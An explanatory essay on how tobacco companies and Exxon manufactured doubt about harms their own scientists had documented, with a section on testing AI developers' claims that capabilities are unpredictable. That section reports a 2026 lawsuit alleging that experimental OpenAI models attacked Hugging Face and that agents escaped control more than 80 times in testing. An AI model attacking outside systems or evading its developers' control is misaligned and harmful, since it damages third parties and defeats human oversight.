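# Manufactured uncertainty: how tobacco and oil companies overstated doubt about their products' harms, and how to test AI developers' claims that capabilities cannot be known in advance

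## What manufactured uncertainty is

A company manufactures uncertainty when it publicly creates or exaggerates doubt about a harm beyond what its own evidence supports. Cigarette makers are the standard case, and researchers have made a similar accusation against Exxon over climate change. Suppose a company tells an overseer (anyone with a duty to check the company, such as a regulator, court, legislator, auditor or board member) that nobody can yet know whether its product is dangerous. The claim may be true, it may be false because people inside the company already know, or it may be true because the company deliberately avoided finding out. The overseer should respond very differently to each case, but cannot tell them apart from the claim alone.

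### One sentence, three histories

Suppose a company sells a sealant for wooden floors, and a regulator asks whether the fumes damage the livers of the people who apply it. The company replies, "Nobody yet knows whether the sealant harms the liver."

Perhaps the company has run the standard animal tests, in which the rats stayed healthy, and followed several hundred floor-layers for five years. The floor-layers have slightly more liver disease than other people, but they also work with other solvents, and the company's statisticians cannot separate the causes. The company sends the regulator all of this, with a note on what further study might settle the question. The uncertainty is genuine because the company has made a reasonable effort to find out, still does not know, and says so accurately.

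In another version of this case, the company ran the same tests, and the rats developed scarred livers at doses close to what a floor-layer breathes. A manager filed the report and left it out of the letter. This is concealment, because the company knows something relevant and keeps it from those entitled to it. A rat study does not prove harm in people, so the manager could defend the letter as literally correct, but the regulator is now deciding without the best evidence anyone has.

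Or suppose a toxicologist on the staff proposed the animal tests, but the legal department advised against them because a bad result would help anyone who later sued, so the company never ran them. Everything in the letter would be true. This is strategic ignorance, in which a company avoids finding out so that it can truthfully say it does not know.

Manufacturing uncertainty differs from concealment and strategic ignorance because it is public: the company promotes more doubt than it has grounds for. The maker with the scarred rats does this if it pays a consultant to tell journalists that the science is far from settled, because its own files support less doubt than the consultant expresses. The maker that never tested does it if it attacks an outsider's study that it has no grounds to distrust.

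In legal scholarship, *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) distinguishes "trans-scientific" uncertainty, which researchers cannot resolve because they cannot run the experiment, from "preventable" uncertainty, which persists because nobody has invested in reasonable testing. In one of Wagner's examples of the first kind, showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million at the dose people receive would require feeding six million rodents for two years, half of them exposed to the chemical and half not. Preventable uncertainty was surprisingly common. The US National Research Council had identified 33 laboratory tests for long-term hazards, one or two of which were enough for a basic screen. Yet in 1984 it found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce.

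A missing test doesn't prove that a company avoided testing on purpose, though. Wagner cites Eads and Reuter, who looked at nine companies and found design work so divided up that officials could wrongly assume someone else in the firm had checked the product's safety. The resulting uncertainty isn't genuine as defined here, because reasonable effort would have prevented it, but nobody skipped the check so that the company could truthfully say it didn't know.

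### Why doubt is worth money

A regulator has to justify restricting a product, and a person who sues over an injury has to show that the product caused it. A seller who can raise the amount of proof they need gains more time to sell the product.

*Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) details a clear example involving aspirin. By 1980, four studies had found that children with chicken pox or flu were more likely to develop Reye's syndrome, a rare illness of the brain and liver, if they took aspirin. About one in three children who developed it died. The federal Centers for Disease Control alerted doctors, but the aspirin industry listed 17 flaws in the studies and called for more reliable ones. With help from the White House budget office, it delayed a major public education programme for two years and mandatory warning labels for four. The industry did this by keeping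 the question open, without having to show that aspirin was safe for these children. Doctors and hospitals had reported 555 cases in 1980; two decades after the government required the labels in 1986, there were only a few each year.

The incentive can be even stronger in the courts. Someone who blames a chemical for a cancer must use scientific research to show that it more likely than not caused the disease. If nobody has tested the chemical, that research does not exist. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". She also describes a "penalty for knowledge", because a company that tests its chemical and finds a hazard has produced the evidence its opponents lacked. Some courts protect a company that did all the research possible at the time, but others do not, and a company cannot be sure which court it will face. Her argument covers harms that develop slowly and have many possible causes.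 When an injury appears immediately, or a disease is so rare that it points to a single substance, plaintiffs can prove their case much more easily, so ignorance protects the company less.

Wagner (2004) later argued that when the stakes are high, companies both resist producing incriminating information and spend money to discredit public research that points to harm.

Even when evidence exists, whether it is considered sufficient depends largely on who sets the standard of proof. Michaels and Monforton describe Parlodel, a drug that stopped milk production after childbirth. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration asked the maker to stop selling it for that purpose, relying on case reports, animal studies and the drug's known effect on blood pressure. When women who had suffered strokes and heart attacks then sued, judges in several jurisdictions would not let juries hear experts who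 agreed with the agency based on the same kinds of evidence. Arguably, a plaintiff seeking damages should have to meet a higher standard than an agency trying to prevent strokes. But sellers benefit when agencies are held to the courtroom standard too, and Michaels and Monforton report that the US Chamber of Commerce was lobbying for this.

### Why the tactic is hard to catch

Science always involves some doubt. Researchers cannot feed a suspected poison to people to see what dose causes cancer, so they extrapolate from studies of animals, or of workers whose exposure nobody measured properly at the time. A company that wants to cast doubt on the evidence will therefore find real gaps in it. Some of the 17 flaws alleged in the aspirin studies may well have been real. The weak step in the argument is concluding from such flaws that nobody should warn parents yet.

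The individual statements can also be true. A public service announcement funded by the aspirin industry claimed, "We do know that no medication has been proven to cause Reye's." That was defensible on a strict enough reading of "proven". In 1974, after a factory doctor reported four cases of a very rare liver cancer among workers who handled vinyl chloride, the government proposed to allow no detectable exposure. The plastics industry's trade association wanted a looser limit. Its public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, advised it to assert publicly that nobody had demonstrated a hazard at the looser limit. This was true, but the firm privately reminded its client that nobody had demonstrated safety at that limit either.

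The absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety when the harm would not have had time to appear. In 1973 makers of dichlorobenzidine, a chemical used in dyes, told regulators that "not a single case" of cancer was attributable to it. But workers at one Upjohn Company plant had switched to it only in the mid-1960s, from a related chemical that everyone agreed caused bladder cancer, a disease that takes many years to appear. The absence of cases was therefore about as likely if the new chemical was dangerous as if it was harmless, so it was little evidence either way. By 1985 cases had begun to appear among people hired after the switch, and a 1995 study found an eight-fold excess risk in that group.

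The accusation is also easy to abuse, because honest sceptics point out flaws and ask for better studies too. The lawyer Schachtman argues in *Manufacturing Consent* that it is unscientific and dangerous to "squelch dissent" by labelling it manufactured doubt. He has a point, since someone who treats every expression of doubt as a tactic has stopped considering the science. Michaels and Monforton themselves concede that environmental activists can also exploit uncertainty, by demanding certainty that a new technology will do no harm. An overseer can't tell honest doubt from dishonest doubt by the wording of a claim, and has to compare the claim with what the company knew and what it decided not to find out. Courts consider roughly the same things when they apply legal tests of dishonesty.

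### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "doubt is our product" comes from a 1969 memo inside the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Three bodies of work have made the practice it describes a subject of study. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran US workplace safety regulation, argues that companies facing regulation routinely magnify scientific uncertainty, often through hired experts, to delay rules and compensation. The historian Robert Proctor, in his opening chapter to Proctor and Schiebinger (2008), *Agnotology*, argues that ignorance is sometimes produced deliberately, and he distinguishes this from the ignorance everyone starts with and the ignorance that remains because researchers chose to study other things. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, historians of science, argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that a few politically conservative scientists helped prolong controversies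 over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming long after most researchers had agreed.

The idea of strategic ignorance arose separately, in sociology. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) treats not knowing as an asset that helps people and institutions deny liability after a crisis.

It is hard to say how common manufactured uncertainty is. Michaels, who has seen many corporate crises at close range, writes in *Science for Sale* (2020) that few chief executives respond to public alarm by hiring the best scientists to find out whether the problem is real. But a company that tests early, finds a hazard and quietly drops the product seldom ends up in a lawsuit or a history book, so the known cases will overstate how often companies behave badly, though they are better evidence of how the tactic works.

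### The same claim about AI

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, according to a California State Assembly committee paper, the computer compares the model's predictions with the actual outcomes and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the difference. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a passage of text. Engineers choose the data and the method, but they do not program each ability individually, so they have to find out what the model can do.

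A capability is something an AI model can do, such as finding security flaws in software, whether or not anyone has tested for it. A capability test, or "evaluation", gives the model such tasks and scores the results. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1 unexpected capabilities* points out that a success shows the capability exists, while a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong wording or setting. The dye makers' claim of "not a single case" had the same weakness.

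The claim at issue is that nobody, including the developers who train advanced AI models, can know in advance what the next model will be able to do or what risks it will bring. Part of this claim is plainly right. Anthropic, a leading developer, summarised its own 2022 research by saying that a model's overall performance rises predictably with its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, but that its individual capabilities cannot be predicted ahead of time. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls new capabilities "often difficult to predict, even for developers". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) holds that, in the years when progress came mainly from bigger training runs, the predictable rise in overall performance let regulators estimate roughly how large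 an advance a new model would be. These positions are compatible, just as a teacher may know that a class will score about ten points higher next year without knowing which pupil will solve which problem. A developer's claim that "nobody can know" is therefore too vague to judge as a whole until the developer says which capability it means and how precise a forecast it is ruling out.

The claim that AI capabilities cannot be known in advance does not show why someone is making it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the unexpected arrival of dangerous capabilities as a reason to regulate developers, but a developer can cite the same fact as an excuse. The closer resemblance to the chemical industry is in the incentives. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the parties who could foresee harmful AI behaviour, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive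 to do so.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports the stronger phrase "entirely foreseeable". The state also accuses OpenAI of concealment, alleging that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give investigators the details, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The court has not yet tested these allegations. OpenAI answers that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to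 understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". In that reply, OpenAI does not say when the labs identified the challenge, or whether what they knew by July was enough to predict an attack of this kind.

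## What cigarette companies knew, said and chose not to learn

A leak and a run of lawsuits in the 1990s made public tens of millions of pages from the American cigarette companies' files. Historians and a federal judge have since compared what the companies' scientists wrote with what the companies told smokers in the same years.

The fullest comparison of what the cigarette companies knew with what they said comes from a racketeering suit that the US government brought in 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers. The Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, filed in November 2007 when the companies appealed, sets out her findings and the documents behind them. Government lawyers picked the most damaging papers from an enormous archive, so the best check on their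 selection is Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), which argues that the companies honestly disagreed with a changing science and paid for a great deal of good research.

### What the companies' scientists wrote

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research on tobacco and cancer for the company. He concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. By itself, the survey shows only that Reynolds knew about research that was available to any doctor.

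Results from the companies' own laboratories are better evidence, because outsiders couldn't see them. According to the Department of Justice, Brown & Williamson had identified carcinogens in tobacco smoke by 1952. In 1956 scientists at Reynolds isolated benzpyrene, which they called "highly carcinogenic", and wrote that their method disposed of the main criticisms of earlier work. They wanted the company to remove almost all such compounds from cigarette smoke. Finding a carcinogen in smoke doesn't prove that smokers inhale enough of it to get cancer, so a Reynolds scientist could still have had real doubts in 1956. But an internal report from 1962 called the accumulated evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". That was two years before the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, announced that smoking causes lung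 cancer.

Philip Morris's papers show a similar pattern. In 1958 its research director wrote that evidence "is building up that heavy cigarette smoking contributes to lung cancer". When the Surgeon General's report came out in 1964, the company privately acknowledged "little basis for disputing the findings". In 1966 the head of its programme on the biological effects of smoke concluded that smoking could cause gross lung damage, in a report marked "not to be taken from this room".

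These are dated documents by people whose job was to know. William Farone, who directed applied research at Philip Morris from 1977 to 1984, went further and testified that he had never talked with a scientist there who said that smoking doesn't cause disease. Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants replied that the company had fired Farone and that he wanted revenge. The case about the 1950s and 1960s doesn't depend on his testimony.

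The evidence on nicotine is harder to interpret. From the early 1960s, British American Tobacco (BAT), the London parent of Brown & Williamson, paid for research into how nicotine acts on the body, and the group was still studying it in the 1980s. On July 17, 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, assessed the coming Surgeon General's report in an internal paper covered in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. He wrote that nicotine was addictive and said, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine."

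The companies spent years denying that smoking was addictive, but the word had no settled meaning, so Yeaman's statement is a less plain admission than it sounds. Philip Morris USA pointed out that the Surgeon General's 1964 report classed smoking as a habit because the accepted definition of addiction required things like intoxication and antisocial behaviour. A later Surgeon General adopted a broader definition in 1988, based on whether people used a drug compulsively, whether it affected the mind, and whether those effects reinforced the use. A company that denied "addiction" in 1970 could therefore have been using the official definition. One of the government's own experts agreed at trial that the companies had never denied that smoking was hard to give up. Yeaman's paper is still awkward for Brown & Williamson, because its senior lawyer had privately used the word in its ordinary sense.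 The documents on lung cancer are stronger evidence, because nobody disputed what the term meant.

### What the companies told the public

In December 1953 the presidents of Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to deal with growing public alarm about smoking. They hired Hill and Knowlton, the public relations firm that would advise plastics makers on vinyl chloride twenty years later. According to the Department of Justice, the firm first sought an understanding that no company would try to win customers by hinting that its cigarettes were safer than a rival's, for example by claiming that a filter or a better leaf made them "less likely to cause you-know-what". The companies denied agreeing to this. They noted that health claims continued in advertisements after the meeting and that they competed hard over tar levels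 later in the decade.

On January 4, 1954, cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They stated that medical research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about the cause, and that there was no proof that smoking was a cause. They also said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research.

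Much of this was defensible at the time. Kessler herself found that scientists reached no consensus between 1953 and 1964, though the evidence grew. Philip Morris USA quoted the government's lawyers conceding that statements from before 1964 "may not have been literally false". The sentence about the companies' beliefs is harder to defend, given Teague's survey and the carcinogens the companies had already found in smoke. But a chemist's survey doesn't establish what five company presidents thought, and the government's lawyers acknowledged on appeal that the companies may have hoped further research would support them.

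The companies repeated the same position for more than forty years while the evidence changed. In June 1955 researchers reported on 188,000 American men they had been following. Those who smoked 40 cigarettes a day died from proven lung cancer at 90 times the rate of non-smokers. Timothy Hartnett, who chaired the companies' new research committee, replied that the study did not establish cause and effect, according to *Cause of Lung Cancer*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. Hartnett was strictly right, because a study that only observes people cannot rule out every other difference between smokers and non-smokers, but those differences could explain very little of a ratio that large.

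Two years later, the committee issued a press release responding to the Surgeon General's report of benzpyrene in cigarette smoke. It said that scientists "have not actually succeeded in isolating the substance from tobacco smoke". Reynolds's scientists had isolated it the year before. This is a clear private-public gap, meaning a difference between what a company records internally and what it tells outsiders on the same question at the same time. But the committee spoke for several companies, and whoever drafted the release may not have seen the Reynolds report.

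Philip Morris had no such excuse for what it said about smoking during pregnancy. In 1969 Helmut Wakeham, its vice-president for research and development, told executives that smokers have smaller babies and that smaller babies "suffer detrimental effects all through life". In 1971 the company's chairman, Joseph Cullman, said on national television that these babies were "just as healthy" as others, and that some women would prefer to have smaller ones.

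From 1958 the companies spoke together through a trade body, the Tobacco Institute, to which they paid more than $600 million over the next four decades, according to the Department of Justice. The institute advised that the best publicity stories cast doubt on cause and effect, and that their headlines should emphasize "Controversy! Contradiction! Other factors! Unknowns!" It applied this advice in a 1970 *Washington Post* advertisement, claiming in the headline that after 20 years of research "the question about smoking and health is still a question". In a 1972 internal memo, Fred Panzer, one of the institute's vice-presidents, described the policy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*). Panzer also wrote that the industry had used this single strategy for nearly twenty years in litigation, politics and public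 opinion (SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal*).

Cigarette companies were still disputing the link between smoking and disease in the late 1990s. Reynolds called it "an open controversy" in a 1984 press release. In 1997 the chief executive of Philip Morris's parent company maintained that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer, and said that if anyone did, he would probably shut the company down "instantly to get a better hold of things".

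There was more real doubt about second-hand smoke, a newer question. Early studies were few, measured exposure crudely, and found much smaller risks than the studies of smokers had. Philip Morris USA cited a private letter in which the Surgeon General called it "supportable" in 1986 to say that the available data did not establish a health hazard. The companies could reasonably have argued that the data were thin, but they went further after a 1981 study of more than 90,000 non-smoking Japanese women found more lung cancer among the wives of heavy smokers. The Tobacco Institute announced that a mathematical error invalidated the study. The industry's consultant told the institute that its claim was wrong and the study was right, and the scientific director of the German manufacturers' association agreed. The institute ran its press release anyway, in a campaign that reached more than 56 million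 people.

Public statements are the best-documented part of the case, since the companies printed or broadcast them. The Japanese episode is perhaps the most useful example, because the institute made a specific claim about arithmetic, which is easier to test than nearly all claims of uncertainty, and then learned from its own adviser that the claim was false.

### The "Doubt is our product" memo

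This memo came from Brown & Williamson, as SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* shows. Writers sometimes credit it to R.J. Reynolds, perhaps because Brown & Williamson merged into Reynolds in 2004. The usual date is 1969, though the government's lawyers put it in 1967. John Burgard, the executive vice-president for sales and public relations, ordered the project, and Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, probably wrote the memo with colleagues in marketing.

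They proposed that Brown & Williamson run advertisements with text defending cigarettes alongside the usual pictures. They called doubt the "product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" about smoking and disease that the public already had in mind, and because it could establish a controversy. The company later developed advertisements of this kind for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

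Philip Morris USA and the other companies complained that the government had quoted only one line of the document. The rest includes the sentence "Truth is our message because of its power to withstand a conflict" and advice to keep to well-documented facts. The companies have a point. The project's first stated objective was to remove from millions of minds "the false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. People who write that for colleagues may well believe it, and marketing staff may never have seen what the chemists had found.

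So although the memo is good evidence of a plan to spread doubt, it does little to show that its authors knew the doubt was unfounded. The company's early laboratory work and the published science five years after the Surgeon General's report are better evidence that they knew.

### How the research council worked

In the Frank Statement, the companies promised to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which was renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. The organization lasted 45 years under the two names, and its history shows how a company can pay for real science and still use it to mislead.

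The companies supplied the money, and nationally known scientists ran the programme, starting with the geneticist Clarence Cook Little. A board of outside scientists chose which applications to fund. Grantees worked at universities and hospitals and were free to publish their findings. According to Philip Morris USA, the council gave more than $300 million in 1,335 grants to nearly 1,200 scientists at about 300 institutions, who produced at least 6,400 publications. Reports by the Surgeon General and the Food and Drug Administration cited this research hundreds of times. A witness for the companies testified that no grantee had ever complained of interference, and the government produced nobody to contradict him.

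The council had leeway in choosing which questions to fund. Sheldon Sommers, its scientific director for much of the 1980s, testified that relevance to smoking and health was not the main test for an application, and that scientific merit counted at least as much. That is a respectable way to award grants, but it meant that a strong study of how cancer begins could beat a weaker study of whether cigarettes cause it. Such a programme can produce thousands of sound papers, with nothing falsified, and leave the main question barely closer to an answer. Researchers have since modelled this effect.

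The companies then advertised how much research they had funded. In a 1968 pamphlet, the Tobacco Institute boasted of more than 300 independent health studies and told readers that the question of whether cigarettes cause disease was "still unanswered". By the end of 1974 it had printed over a million copies of the pamphlet in its various versions. In a 1972 press release it gave the industry's spending as $40 million and lamented that the critical answers were "still unknown". Kessler held, in a finding that the Department of Justice quoted on appeal, that the council's scientific programme was "always subservient to the goal of public relations". The budgets are consistent with that finding. Over roughly the same decades, the companies gave the Tobacco Institute about twice what the council gave to scientists, though the institute also had other business, such as lobbying.

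A smaller programme called Special Projects ran alongside the grants from 1966 to 1990. The industry's lawyers directed it, and the scientific board had no say in it. The companies themselves described its purpose as litigation and regulation. They insisted that it was kept apart from the grants, with its own budget, and that researchers were asked to write "Special Project" when acknowledging the money, though readers would have had to know what that phrase meant. The lawyers' role in picking projects is well documented in the industry's own correspondence, which *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined after the Brown & Williamson papers were leaked.

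It is less clear whether the main grants also avoided the central question. In 1970 Wakeham wrote in an internal Philip Morris document that the company was interested in "evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. In 1978 someone outside Lorillard sent one of its senior scientists a list of "Subjects to Be Avoided" by the council. The companies said that nobody acted on the list. That year the council's lawyers advised against funding a study of nicotine and the nervous system. Sommers, then a member of the scientific board, protested that the council should rename itself the Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research. The study received funding two months later.

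The council's most direct attempt to answer the question was a contract with Microbiological Associates, a laboratory that exposed mice to cigarette smoke to see whether they developed lung cancer. In January 1979 Thomas Osdene, a scientist at Philip Morris, objected that the project's main mission "seems to be to prove that smoking causes cancer". The council declined a third long-term study in 1980. The government considered this suppression, but the council had paid for two large studies to run to the end, and the laboratory's own project director agreed that the board could reasonably have expected a third to fail as well. In 1984 the council printed the laboratory's final report in full, with a foreword that another of the laboratory's scientists later called technically true but "seriously misleading". The council also paid for the time the laboratory's scientists spent on a 1986 journal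 article, in which they reported that smoke was weakly carcinogenic in mouse lungs. Allan Brandt, a historian who testified for the government, conceded that the council and the companies' own laboratories eventually covered every area of research on smoking and disease. The evidence is much clearer about how the industry used the council's research than about whether the industry distorted it.

### What the companies avoided finding out

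Strategic ignorance is the hardest part of the case to prove, because a study that nobody ran leaves no results. The government alleged that the manufacturers had a "Gentlemen's Agreement" not to test their commercial cigarettes on live animals in their own American laboratories, and to share with one another any method they discovered for making a safer cigarette. The ban on testing would have kept the most damaging kind of evidence out of each company's files, and the promise to share would have removed much of the reward for making a safer product.

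Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants admitted the sharing but gave it an innocent explanation. In May 1968 tobacco executives had told Wilbur Cohen, the US health secretary, that they had informally agreed to share any such discovery, and the industry had just joined a government working group on less hazardous cigarettes. The defendants conceded only that "various individuals within the industry at various times may have believed" that an agreement restricting animal tests existed. They pointed out that companies did carry out biological research, both in-house and through contractors. The concession is odd because a ban that employees believe exists can stop research even if the companies' presidents never agreed to it, though it does not prove that they did.

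In 1970, R.J. Reynolds closed the laboratory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where its biologists had been exposing animals to smoke, and dismissed the staff. The closure is undisputed, but the motive has to be inferred. Companies close laboratories for many reasons, but it is hard to explain the decision to stop studying the biology of smoke six years after the Surgeon General's report by a lack of questions worth researching.

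Philip Morris instead bought a laboratory in Germany, INBIFO, so that it could get answers while keeping the research at a distance. Its chief executive wrote that doing this in Europe seemed "relatively lacking in risk and unattractive repercussions in this country". In 1982 INBIFO's scientists found that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette, which makes up most of second-hand smoke, was about three times as toxic to rats as the smoke that smokers inhale. According to the Department of Justice, Philip Morris shared such results with other manufacturers, but of 106 studies in a 1994 status report it had published only four, the few that favoured the industry. Meanwhile, Reynolds promised in its 1984 advertisements that "when we find the answers, you'll hear about it". Once Philip Morris had the results, withholding them was concealment, but an overseer who looked only at the company's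 American laboratories would have mistaken it for ignorance.

Philip Morris also had scientists in Virginia, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, who studied nicotine's effects on rats until the company shut their laboratory in 1984. Its parent company's lawyers later wrote to both men. *The Defendants Caused the Charged Mailings and Wire Transmissions*, a set of findings that the government appears to have drafted for the court, quotes the letter to Mele, in which the lawyers accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement and threatened action over any further breach. At Reynolds, an in-house lawyer advised against paying to publish a 1990 study that had linked lung cancer to second-hand smoke at home. Both companies already had some results and tried to control who heard of them. The tobacco files contain more evidence of this than of companies that did not know.

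### How the papers came out

For forty years very few people outside the industry could have made these comparisons. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, stole copies of the company's papers. According to Frontline, Dick Scruggs, a lawyer, and Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, passed them to Congress. Someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent another set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of articles on these papers, which the American Medical Association's journal published in July 1995. The articles also drew on papers that the researchers obtained from Congress and from a former BAT officer.

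One person chose what to copy, so a sceptic could fairly ask what the remaining files contained. Discovery answered that. This is the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can compel each side to hand over documents and answer questions. Moore had brought the first state suit in 1994, to recover what Mississippi had spent on treating smokers, and other states followed. In 1998 the companies reached a settlement with 46 of them, as The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* recounts, and agreed as part of it to keep the documents from the suits open to the public. The federal case added more. In her final order Kessler required the companies to go on publishing documents from American smoking suits for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al.*

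Philip Morris employees deleted some emails before the trial. In July 2004, two months before it began, Kessler found that eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had broken both her order to preserve evidence and the company's own policies. She barred all eleven from testifying and fined the company $250,000 for each of them, a total of $2.75 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. Philip Morris USA said employees had "inadvertently deleted e-mail messages" and argued that this had nothing to do with fraud. The sanction doesn't establish what the messages contained, and by 2004 the important science was decades old.

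Her final opinion covers much more than the e-mails. In finding 4034, quoted in *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009), she held that over about fifty years different companies had at different times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents, including scientific reports. She was especially critical of the industry's lawyers. In a passage reproduced in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she wrote that they had sheltered behind "baseless assertions of the attorney client privilege", the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential.

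### The verdict and the companies' answer

The trial lasted nine months. Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person, received written testimony from 162, and admitted nearly 14,000 exhibits. Her 1,652-page opinion contained 4,088 findings of fact. She found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the harm smoking does to smokers and the people around them. She also found that they had lied about addiction while adjusting nicotine levels to sustain it, had sold "light" cigarettes as healthier when they knew otherwise, and had marketed to young people. The Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth* quotes her as writing that they had sold a lethal product "without regard for the human tragedy or social costs".

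Kessler found fraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she also ruled she could not order the expensive anti-smoking programmes that the government and health groups wanted, because an appeals court had limited her to preventing future fraud. In 2009 a higher court upheld her central findings, including those on the companies' intent.

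In their defence, Philip Morris USA and other cigarette companies argued that before 1964 serious scientists with no ties to tobacco doubted that smoking had been proved to cause cancer. One was Lewis Robbins, who was responsible for cancer control at the US Public Health Service and handled the smoking issue there. In 1961 he concluded that there was "no proof", and because scientists traditionally settled such questions by experiment, he did not expect an answer in his lifetime. Several section chiefs at the National Cancer Institute also wanted experimental evidence. The 1964 report relied heavily on statistical studies of populations, which the companies called a new way of deciding what causes a disease. They said that their view was a minority one after the report, but that holding it was not fraud.

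On this account the damaging memos prove little, because people in large companies disagree, and a chemist's opinion does not show that the executive who signed a press release shared it. The companies maintained that the government had never produced a spokesman who did not believe what he said. This is a serious argument and a strong one for 1955, but it is weak for 1971, when Cullman reassured pregnant women two years after Wakeham had told the company's executives the opposite. It is also weak for the Tobacco Institute's campaign against the Japanese study.

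The companies also argued that nobody could have been deceived, because everybody already knew that smoking was dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with their first argument. The economist Kip Viscusi testified for them that smokers had long ago reached "saturation" levels of awareness, and that the public had universally disbelieved what the companies said about causation. If so, the companies argued, their statements did not affect anyone's decision to buy cigarettes and therefore could not be fraud.

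Robert Proctor, a historian who studies manufactured ignorance, has spent years answering this, often as a witness against the companies. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), he accused the industry of "rewriting history" with a story in which "everyone knew but no one had proof". The story helps the companies in court because, if it were true, someone who began smoking in 1962 and later developed lung cancer would have only himself to blame, and the company that told him the danger was unproved would merely have been careful.

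The companies' own papers support Proctor here. Brown & Williamson's marketing staff assumed that the public had already heard the case against cigarettes, so they wanted doubt to compete with it. A senior executive at Philip Morris explained that talk of contradictions and further research would give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". So the campaign targeted smokers who had heard the warnings and might have acted on them. A smoker in 1970 could know what doctors said about cigarettes and still take comfort from reading in a full-page advertisement that the question was open. Internal memos can't show how many did. Viscusi may be right that most people didn't believe the companies, but the companies kept spending money to persuade the public until the late 1990s.

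## Exxon's private climate forecasts and its public doubt

Exxon's scientists warned its executives in 1977 that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet, and by 1982 they were estimating by how much. From the late 1990s until at least 2015, its chief executives told the public that the science was too uncertain for such predictions. The accusation resembles the one against the cigarette makers, but most of the tobacco papers came out because courts ordered the companies to hand them over. Journalists and archivists collected the Exxon papers, and the company later posted many of them itself, so outsiders have seen far fewer. But some of the Exxon papers contain graphs of future temperatures, which researchers can compare with the temperatures recorded over the following decades.

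### What the scientists told management

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. According to *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023), Black showed a graph by an outside climate scientist, J. Murray Mitchell, projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Black also stressed the shortcomings of the climate models of the day.

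Exxon then began its own climate research. Morrel Cohen, a senior scientist, joined its research company in 1981. In Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models*, he recalled his surprise that people in the laboratory were "very aware of the greenhouse effect".

Several papers from these years are available in full because ExxonMobil's lawyer filed them in a Massachusetts court, as exhibits to the *Affidavit of Justin Anderson* (2020). In December 1980 two Exxon researchers, Henry Shaw and P. P. McCall, wrote that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would most likely cause 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. Exxon calculated that the doubling would happen around 2060. A few climatologists had calculated only about 0.25°C of warming, but Shaw and McCall reported that the scientific community did not hold that work "in high regard".

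In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran Exxon's theoretical and mathematical sciences laboratory, summarised its findings for headquarters. He wrote that "a clear scientific consensus has emerged" around the same figure of 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. He added that the consensus was not unanimous, and described one of the most serious objections. The MIT professor Reginald Newell had proposed that extra heat at the equator would mostly evaporate water instead of raising temperatures, which might greatly reduce the warming. When Cohen's team put this mechanism into a simple climate model, it held down temperatures near the equator, but the poles warmed more to compensate, and the global average stayed well within the consensus range.

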